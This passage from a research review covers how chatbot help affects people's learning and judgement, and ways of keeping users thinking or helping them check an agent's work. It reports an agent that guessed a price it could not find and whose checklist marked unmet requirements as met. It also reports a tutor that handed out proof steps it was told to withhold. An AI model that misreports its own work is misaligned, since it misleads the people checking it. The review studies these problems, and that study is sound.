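Three language models labeled each message by its purpose, and a message could have several labels. "I'm thinking 5, it sets up nicely for future opportunities, diagonally" counted as thinking aloud, and "What should I do now?" counted as a request for the solution. Other labels covered thanks, comments and questions about the rules or the board. On a blind sample, the models agreed almost perfectly with a human coder about solution requests (0.94) but only fairly well about thinking aloud (0.62), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

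The Connect Four study of 139 people was exploratory. People who thought aloud in a larger share of their messages did somewhat better without the chatbot (correlation 0.18). Good players also asked for solutions, but they included some reasoning in 8.6 percent of those requests, compared with 1.4 percent for weaker players.

The Othello study then tested these patterns on 111 people, each of whom had to send at least five messages. Thinking aloud correlated with holding more discs at the end of the unassisted games (+0.36), while requesting solutions correlated with holding fewer (−0.22, 95 percent confidence interval −0.40 to −0.03). The second correlation is fragile, since it was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for thinking aloud.

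People who asked for solutions more often tended to finish the assisted game with more discs (a correlation of +0.38), while thinking aloud had no correlation with discs. Li, Bianchi and colleagues describe two people, picked as extreme cases. One typed "where?!" and then "now?" four times, all within 68 seconds. They won with 33 of the 64 discs, then averaged 24 alone. The other explained each move they were considering, which revealed that they didn't know pieces could be captured diagonally. The assistant corrected them, and they averaged 36 discs alone, the joint best result. If they had only asked where to play, the assistant could not have detected the misunderstanding.

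The assistant's replies fit the same pattern. People did better alone if more of the replies they got described the position (+0.23), and worse if more named the best move (−0.24). The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, and the labels for descriptions of the position were less reliable.

The researchers showed that a person's wording changes the assistant's reply. They took real messages, changed one feature and sent both versions to the assistant with the same board and conversation. When they changed a question about a particular move into a request for the best one, the share of replies that named the best move rose from 46 to 94 percent. When they changed a question about the next move into one about the last move, the share that described the board rose from 16 to 94 percent. These results show a causal effect on the reply, but they don't show whether wording affects how well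 people play afterwards.

"Thinking aloud" is also a broad label that includes messages such as "Is a7 good? that's my initial thought". The chatbot answered messages like this directly far more often than other kinds of thinking aloud, but the researchers found no reliable difference in later performance between the kinds.

### Could prior skill explain it?

People who already understood the game might both talk more about it and play better. Li, Bianchi and colleagues therefore excluded self-described skilled players and anyone who confidently found the right first move. For everyone else, they adjusted for that first move, the person's confidence in it and their self-rated skill. The link between thinking aloud and playing better barely changed, and it also held when they adjusted for how much people wrote.

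The adjustment leaves most differences in skill in place because it relies on poor measures of skill. Another 100 people played the same Othello puzzles with no assistant, and in that group none of the three measures predicted how well people did in the later games. The researchers accept this and say that thinking aloud may be a result of paying attention to the board.

The comparison with the no-AI group also gave a different result from the fraction trials. People with the assistant held more discs than those without AI (27.3 compared with 21.5), but in the later games, without it, they held only 0.25 more (confidence interval −0.58 to +1.09). Those who had thought aloud in at least 40 percent of their messages beat the no-AI group by 1.8 discs, and no other group differed reliably from it.

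The Othello study found no visible harm from AI help. One possible reason is that beginners learn little from playing a single position without help, so using the assistant replaced little useful practice. The study also admitted only people who had written a good prompt in a screening task, and they may use a chatbot better than most people.

### Ten years of mathematics problems

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for effects of AI outside the laboratory, using 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require students to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students use chatbots to skip the work, the time they spend on word problems should fall relative to the time they spend on graph problems after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

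Over the next eleven quarters, relative study time fell by 26.9 percent among college students, 31.3 percent among high school students and 9.0 percent among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. Because the researchers averaged logarithms of time, the college figure could mean that every student took about a quarter less time, or that students finished about one problem in seven in a tenth of the usual time and did the rest as before.

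On a placement test that many US colleges use, response times for word problems fell by 11.6 percent relative to graph problems among students who took the test unsupervised, but didn't change among students supervised in person. Students therefore hadn't simply become quicker at word problems.

To see whether students had also learned less, Rismanchian and colleagues used questions that the placement system assigns at random, from a test students take after a period of practice. In 6,698 supervised answers, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, though the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 44 percent. If 60 percent of answers had been right before, a 25 percent fall in the odds would leave about 53 percent right afterwards. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent.

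Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain both results. It is the obvious explanation for the unsupervised rise, but the supervised fall could have another cause. Students who had become worse at word problems for some other reason, such as weaker reading after the pandemic, would do worse under supervision and could still use a chatbot when unsupervised. Word and graph problems did follow parallel trends before ChatGPT, which counts against this, but these data begin only in mid-2020. The study also has no data on who used AI, and its data on study time and test results come from different groups of students.

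### Tutors that hold back the answer

If copying answers harms learning, an AI that makes students work first should do less harm. A 2025 experiment by Bastani and others, with about 1,000 high school students, supports this. According to Rismanchian and colleagues, unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved students' scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered their later exam scores by 17 percent. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, report that a version with tutoring guardrails reduced this loss. However, they also describe a 90-minute programming experiment by Bassner and others, in which ordinary ChatGPT and an AI tutor that gave hints both raised scores on the exercise, but neither led to significantly more learning than working without AI.

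Chen and colleagues ran a trial with 153 students in a university course on mathematical proofs. They randomly gave some students earlier access to two tools, a chatbot and a page that commented on a proof only after the student submitted an attempt. Students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework but did no better or worse on the next exam, which they took without AI. The other students were free to use outside chatbots for homework, which may have narrowed any difference.

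Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score about 3 points lower. Requests for comments on a finished attempt showed no such link. This part of the study was not randomized, and less confident students sent more messages. The analysis adjusted for confidence and earlier scores, but some students may have used the chatbot more because they were stuck on the new material. The data therefore do not justify Chen and colleagues' recommendation against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor.

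The chatbot had instructions not to give final answers or complete proof steps. But when one student wrote "I don't know, tell me", it gave the next step, and when the student then wrote "Tell me the answer", it gave the step after that. A tutor instructed to withhold answers may not do so for long, so a study of such a tutor has to check whether it gave them.

The best evidence that AI can improve learning is Li, Bray and colleagues' *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics, over three semesters. The researchers randomly chose which instructors would introduce AI tools of their own design immediately and which would wait a term. They compared scores on exams taken without AI, mostly supervised and on paper, with those from earlier years. Scores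 rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students and 0.26 in the analysis of whole classes. A rise of 0.32 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile.

Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer, though one instructor complained that the AI "kept giving out details" however often they changed its instructions. But the typical class combined several kinds of tool, including practice questions, role-play and help with finding course material. The trial was too small to establish which of them worked, so it can't show that withholding answers caused the gain. The gain may also have come from instructors fitting the tool closely to their own exam or putting more effort into teaching that term.

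Good AI tutoring can also match human tutoring. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from human and AI tutors on questions from the GRE, a US graduate school admission test. The tutors knew which questions a student had missed before the tutoring but never saw the final test. The researchers left out sessions where students made little effort, so the result may not apply to students who just want to finish the work.

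The timing of the AI's help may also matter. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints for incorrect programs. On a follow-up test, those who had AI help from the start averaged 4.75 out of 10, compared with 5.67 for those who got it later and 5.70 for those who had none. Only 62 of the 97 students took this test. The group with help from the start had also been weaker to begin with, so the comparison uses 20 of its members whose earlier scores were similar to the other groups'.

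### The experiment that is missing

The trials with fractions, reading and Trio show that having an AI that gives answers can worsen people's unassisted performance soon afterwards. They don't show that the way people talk to the AI affects that performance, because people chose for themselves whether to ask for hints, explanations or answers. Older research on learning makes such an effect plausible. Li, Bianchi and colleagues cite a review of 64 studies in which students learned moderately more when prompted to explain material to themselves, though most of those students weren't talking to a chatbot that would give them the answer a moment later.

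To close the gap, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups, three of which would use the same assistant. The first group would state a tentative answer and a reason before each request, the second would ask for solutions directly, the third would use the assistant as they liked, and the fourth would work alone. The researchers would test skill properly beforehand, instead of relying on the weak measures used in the game studies. They would also have to read the messages, since people who must give a reason may just type "I think c8" and wait for the answer. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.20 in the second fraction trial, they would need about 400 people in each group.

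The assistant's behavior needs a similar test. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes comparing a tutor that withholds answers, one that can explain them, and no tutor. Students would take a test without AI two weeks after finishing a unit.

Even a two-week follow-up would be longer than most current ones. The fraction, reading, programming and game studies tested people in the same session, and the university trials tested them weeks or at most a term later. Liu and colleagues do cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates' performance remained lower after AI-assisted coursework. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure whether people acquire a skill, but not on the scale at which people use AI.

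Nearly all of this research also concerns people who were learning or practicing something, not experts who stop doing a task they know well. Ana could already draw up a budget when she opened the chat. To find out whether she still could after five years of asking a chatbot, researchers would have to follow people like her for years and occasionally have them draw up a budget alone.

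## Tools and working methods meant to keep people thinking

Tutoring systems that hold back the answer suit people who want to learn, but most people who open a chatbot want a result. For them, researchers have tried making people think before they see or accept the AI's answer, letting them inspect or edit its reasoning, and helping them check its finished work. Several of these methods made people feel more in control or more confident without helping them catch more mistakes. Making people think first has the best record, though it has also failed.

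### Thinking before accepting the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts people and makes them think before they can go on. Doctors and pilots used such features, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", long before chatbots. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), the best-known test with AI advice, had people answer first, then see the AI's suggestion and revise. Someone who already has an answer can compare it with the AI's and has a reason to look again if the two differ. If Ana had worked out her monthly insurance cost before she opened the table, the $60 would have surprised her.

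The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions. In some rounds, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. These are the results for picking the right ingredient:

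| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI on questions the AI got wrong. Accuracy over all questions hardly changed, which implies that people with forcing functions did slightly worse when the AI was right. Based on the averages, they answered about 67 percent of those questions correctly, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the advice immediately. That difference is a rough estimate and could be close to zero.

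The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Forcing functions also don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a trial in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. The 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

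People can't easily answer first when they want a chatbot to write a long document. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) therefore asked participants about the AI's plan, the list of steps it proposes to follow. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or analyzing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and the draft contained the same error.

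Everyone first judged whether the work was ready. One group then chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed about the project. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then judged the work again.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to the mental load people reported. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Yet people thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one. Ghosh and colleagues gave everyone the same finished drafts and didn't let people do the tasks themselves, so the trial covers reviewing drafts but not writing them.

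### Training in prompting

Training acts even earlier, since it aims to improve what people type. In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines*, Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues (2025) trained 107 adults who had rarely or never used ChatGPT. Each person watched an introductory video about AI, then tried in three conversations to get ChatGPT to teach them about the threats of social media. After that, they learned one of three sets of prompting guidelines and had three more conversations on the same subject.

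The researchers wrote the first set of rules, which told people to define roles, lay out the steps of the conversation, use short sentences and name the subtopics they cared about. The second set came from earlier research and told people to give the chatbot a persona and have it ask the questions. ChatGPT suggested the third set, which covered tone, clarity, interactivity and giving one instruction at a time.

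The rule that the chatbot asks the questions seems the most likely to keep people thinking, because their replies have to contain their own input. Maier and colleagues suggest a similar opening stage of questions for writing assistants.

Koyuturk and colleagues measured how well people directed the chatbot, by assessing whether they set out the task clearly and whether the conversation achieved its purpose. They did not measure whether people checked the chatbot's answers. The study also had no untrained group, so any improvement between the first three conversations and the last three could have come from practice alone.

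### Splitting the task into steps

A person who sees only an AI's verdict has to accept or reject it whole. If the AI splits the problem into steps, the person can check each one and may find the step that went wrong. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* with 233 people who checked ten factual claims against extracts from Wikipedia. An AI split each claim into three parts, judged each part and then gave an overall verdict, which was right for seven of the ten claims. The three parts of one claim were that a trade agreement was a treaty, that it extended the trading system to services and that every member of the World Trade Organization was party to it.

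Everyone first judged the claim without the AI's verdict, then saw the verdict and could revise. The groups differed in whether they worked through the three parts themselves and whether they saw the AI's answers to them. Averaging the published results for each claim gives these accuracy figures:

| How people worked | AI wrong (3 claims) | AI right (7 claims) | All 10 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
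| Judged the whole claim, then saw the AI's verdict | 34% | 86% | 71% |
| Same, but also saw the AI's steps | 24% | 86% | 67% |
| Judged each step, then saw the AI's verdict and steps | 34% | 80% | 66% |
| Same, but also rated how useful each document was | 32% | 74% | 62% |

People did best with the simplest procedure. He and colleagues conclude that working in steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading. In those cases, people who worked in steps did better than people who only saw the AI's steps, which seem to have made wrong verdicts more convincing. But on average they did about as well as people who used the simplest procedure. Their accuracy was higher on one misleading verdict (26 percent versus 9) and lower on another (15 percent versus 33).

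Accuracy fell most, from 80 to 50 percent, on a true claim about a Wampanoag chief's naval service. The documents didn't settle one of the claim's three parts, and people who couldn't confirm that part may have rejected the whole claim. A step-by-step check can therefore make people too suspicious when the evidence is merely incomplete.

The group that also rated the documents reported a higher mental load than the other groups and more frustration than the group with the simplest procedure. The researchers had hoped that rating the documents would make people read more carefully, but this group also judged the individual steps less accurately.

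### Editing the model's reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In most chatbots, people can at best read it. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that turns the reasoning into a tree of topics that people can edit, delete or extend. Hippo also pauses with a question when the reasoning depends on something only the person knows, such as their budget for a trip. The model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

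Sixteen people worked through one dilemma with Hippo and another with an ordinary page of editable reasoning. One of the dilemmas was whether to take over the finances of parents in cognitive decline who don't want help. On a seven-point scale, people's average rating of their control over the reasoning was 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the ordinary page. They also gave higher ratings with Hippo for their awareness of the reasoning's assumptions (6.25 compared with 4.69) and their confidence in their decision (6.06 compared with 5.06).

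The pauses seem to have mattered more than the ability to edit. Only four people added their own experiences or opinions to the ordinary page, and one said they didn't know where to start. Everyone answered Hippo's questions, but people rarely changed the tree unless Hippo asked them something. Typing "make it better" leaves out personal input that can shape the answer. One participant, for example, told Hippo that a friend tended to gaslight people, and the final advice included what to say if that happened.

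The dilemmas had no correct answers, so Pang and colleagues couldn't measure whether people decided better. Seven people read the final answer more cautiously than they did with the ordinary page, seven less cautiously and two about the same. One participant trusted the answer more because they had worked on the reasoning behind it. Editing may therefore make some people less likely to check the answer, because they feel it is already partly theirs.

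### Showing the model's reasoning

A simpler option is to show people the chatbot's reasoning and let them judge it. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the US law school admission test. Everyone had to consult a chatbot at least once per problem and could ask follow-up questions. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning first and had to click a button to see the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the chatbot was right exactly half of the time.

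| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Average time for the whole study | 43 min | 59 min | 51 min |

Seeing the reasoning didn't improve people's judgement. The researchers measured judgement more directly by checking whether people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. When a right and a wrong answer from the same person were compared at random, the right one had the higher confidence rating about 59 percent of the time in the first two groups and 56 percent in the third. Chance would be 50 percent, and the differences between groups weren't significant.

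The reasoning also did not clearly raise people's confidence in their own answers, which averaged between 81 and 83 out of 100 in every group. It did raise their trust in the AI and make the chatbot more enjoyable to use. People with the full reasoning overestimated their scores the most, but only because they expected to do about as well as everyone else and solved fewer problems.

The full reasoning came from a smaller open-weight model, because the GPT-5 model used for the other groups provides only summaries. The lower score could therefore come from the length of the reasoning, its quality or the hidden answer. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is cleaner, since both came from GPT-5. People who saw the summary showed more trust than those who saw only the answer, but they were no more accurate. Participants spent some of the extra time on the researchers' additional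 questions about the reasoning.

The button was a mild forcing function, meant to get people to settle on a tentative answer, but people rarely mentioned it when they described what they had done. About 35 percent of that group said they mostly took the chatbot's answer, while 21 percent said they worked out their own first and then compared the two. A pause gives people time to think, but they can use it to read the AI's reasoning instead.

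The reasoning may have failed to help because it took too much effort to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Following several paragraphs of argument about a logic problem can be as hard as solving the problem.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how much they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI. People who reported doing more of this also overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18). So people's belief that they check carefully is poor evidence that a tool or course has taught them to do so.

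### Displays for checking an agent's work

An agent's record of its work can include dozens of actions and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies on how to make such records easier to check, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, which lets people watch and correct an agent as it browses the web.

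In the first study, people used the existing display, which lists every action. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three people noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summaries of tasks an agent had finished. People recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of what the agent had done, 52 percent with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist took longer to use. The summaries covered different tasks, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. People who missed errors often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes that easy to believe.

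In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's full record and compared this display with the ordinary one. People made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the linked checklist and 35 with the ordinary display (77.1 versus 72.9 percent). The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two additional correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers.

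When people caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271. But when they missed one, they were more confident in their judgement with the new display (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so it showed a green check mark next to any requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met. The estimates are imprecise because the study had only 12 people, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues have good reason to worry that the display makes people more confident when they miss an error.

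### Where to place a few checks

People can also check a long task while the agent is still working on it. They usually have time for only a few checks, so the timing matters. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, the gaps between checks should stay the same or grow as the work goes on.

Suppose that Jonas, the choir treasurer, has an agent build a ten-page website and can check it three times. Luo and Ding's main assumptions would then be these:

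- The agent's pages drift further from what Jonas wants with each page since his last check, and they drift equally fast after an early check and a late one.
- Each check removes the same share of the error in the pages since the last one.
- Later checks cost more, because he reads everything the agent has built so far.
- What he wants from the remaining pages doesn't depend on the drafts he sees.

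In the simplest version of the model, the first page after a check has an error of 1, the second an error of 2 and so on. A gap of *d* pages then contains a total error of 1 + 2 + … + *d*, or *d*(*d* + 1)/2. Say that a check leaves 20 percent of the error in the pages it covers, and that reading one page costs as much as 0.4 units of error. If Jonas checks after pages 1, 4 and 9, the gaps are 1, 3 and 5 pages, with errors of 1, 6 and 15. The checks reduce this total of 22 to 4.4, and page 10, which he never checks, adds 1. He reads 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 pages, which costs 5.6. The total is 11.0. The same calculation gives the other rows:

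| Checks after pages | Remaining error | Cost of reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 9 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| 3, 6 and 10 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 28.6 | 2.4 | 31.0 |

With these numbers, the best schedule is to check pages 1, 4 and 9. If reading took no effort, the nearly even spacing in the second row would be best because it leaves the least error. If reading one page took more than 6.6 units of effort, Jonas should make all three checks on the first three pages. Early checks are therefore better in this model only because they leave him less to read.

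Some of these assumptions don't hold for real people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed participants changing their goals after seeing partial results, for example by adding dishes to an order after the agent showed them the menu. Approval fatigue could also make a late check less thorough than an early one. The model leaves out the work of redoing pages built on an early mistake, which would be another reason to check early.

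Luo and Ding also tested five schedules of three checks each, and one with no checks, on 40 literature reviews and ten web pages. Language models did the writing, played the human reviewer and scored the results. The literature reviews scored 3.9 out of 10 without checks and between 4.9 and 5.1 with any of the five schedules. Checking after stages 7, 8 and 9 worked about as well as checking after stages 1, 4 and 9 but required 60 percent more reading.

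The schedule mattered more for the web pages, which scored 7.7 with checks after stages 1, 3 and 6, 6.6 with the late schedule, and 4.4 without checks. Only the late schedule has shrinking gaps between checks, so the experiment barely tests the principle. It gives stronger evidence for making some checks and for not leaving them all until late.

### Single questions and long conversations

Most of these remedies have had little or no testing in long conversations with real people. Buçinca and colleagues used separate questions with one piece of advice each. In the study by He and colleagues, people saw each claim split into parts but couldn't discuss the parts with the AI. Ghosh and colleagues used longer documents, but each task had one fixed plan and one fixed draft. *AI Watchdog* describes cognitive forcing as untested against manipulation in conversations with several turns.

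The logic problems allowed follow-up questions, but each problem started afresh. Hippo prompted people for input several times, though always within one dilemma. The prompting study did use conversations, which averaged about seven messages. The display studies covered long tasks by an agent, but in the second and third the agent had already finished. Luo and Ding's schedules also apply to long tasks, but no person did the checking.

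A forcing function could work differently in a conversation. If Ana estimated her insurance line before the chatbot's first answer, the estimate would be her own. By the third turn, she has read two tables, and her estimate may repeat a figure from one of them. A feature that interrupts her once might help, but if it interrupts her at every turn, she might click through without thinking. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to different numbers of interruptions in the same long task, with errors planted early and late.

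### The objection that people dislike friction

Tools meant to keep people thinking can't help those who stop using them. In *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva predicts that users of consumer products will typically abandon tools that demand mental effort, even if the effort improves their decisions. The article also cites an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people generally preferred to avoid mental effort.

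The trials only partly support this objection. People in the meal experiment rated forcing functions as more complex than advice shown immediately, but not as more mentally demanding. Their wish to use the system often was slightly lower with forcing functions (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), but not significantly. Across the designs, though, people who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Participants' wish to use the tool again was higher with Hippo than with the ordinary page, but not significantly. Two participants later asked to use Hippo for their own questions, while another felt that a model that kept asking for confirmation couldn't be very good.

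These ratings come from single sessions, and people who dislike a tool may still put up with it for an hour. To measure abandonment, researchers would have to give people the tool for weeks and let them switch the friction off.

In a longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides their normal teaching, the tutors had to review at least five conversations a week between students and a chatbot that helped with statistics. The tutors found the work tolerable but repetitive, and they couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. A filter for choosing conversations made the job more stimulating, and a way to share cases with other tutors created a sense of community. The tutors still doubted that their work mattered, probably with reason, since the lecturer used their feedback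 to update the chatbot only once. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface can't fix this if the overseers' corrections have no visible effect.

Riva replies that professionals in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and law may be more willing to accept friction. They also have a reason to accept it. If the rough rates from the meal experiment applied to an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, then in 100 decisions a forcing function would stop people from following about one of the AI's five wrong answers but lead them to reject about five of its 95 right ones. This would do more good than harm only if following wrong advice does more than five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, which might be true of advice to give a dangerous drug but not of advice on planning a party. The rates would probably differ in a hospital, and the failed psychiatric trial suggests that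 high stakes don't guarantee that the method works.

Friction may also mostly help people who already think carefully. In the meal experiment, those who benefited most already enjoyed effortful thinking, according to Communications of the ACM, and in the psychiatric trial, friction failed especially among people who didn't. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments suggest that people who enjoy thinking are also less easily misled in the first place. A forcing function could therefore widen the gap between careful and careless users even if it raised the average. The results from Ghosh and colleagues' trial are more encouraging, because although people's disposition affected how likely they were to revise a judgement, overreliance depended mainly on which question they got.

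One response is to adapt the interruptions to the person. Buçinca's group has built a system that asks questions to gauge how much someone relies on the AI and interrupts more when they rely on it heavily. Another is to interrupt only for decisions where the person's knowledge matters and a mistake would be serious. Ana's chatbot could ask when the insurance bill is due before it fills in that line, but not ask about the restaurant money.
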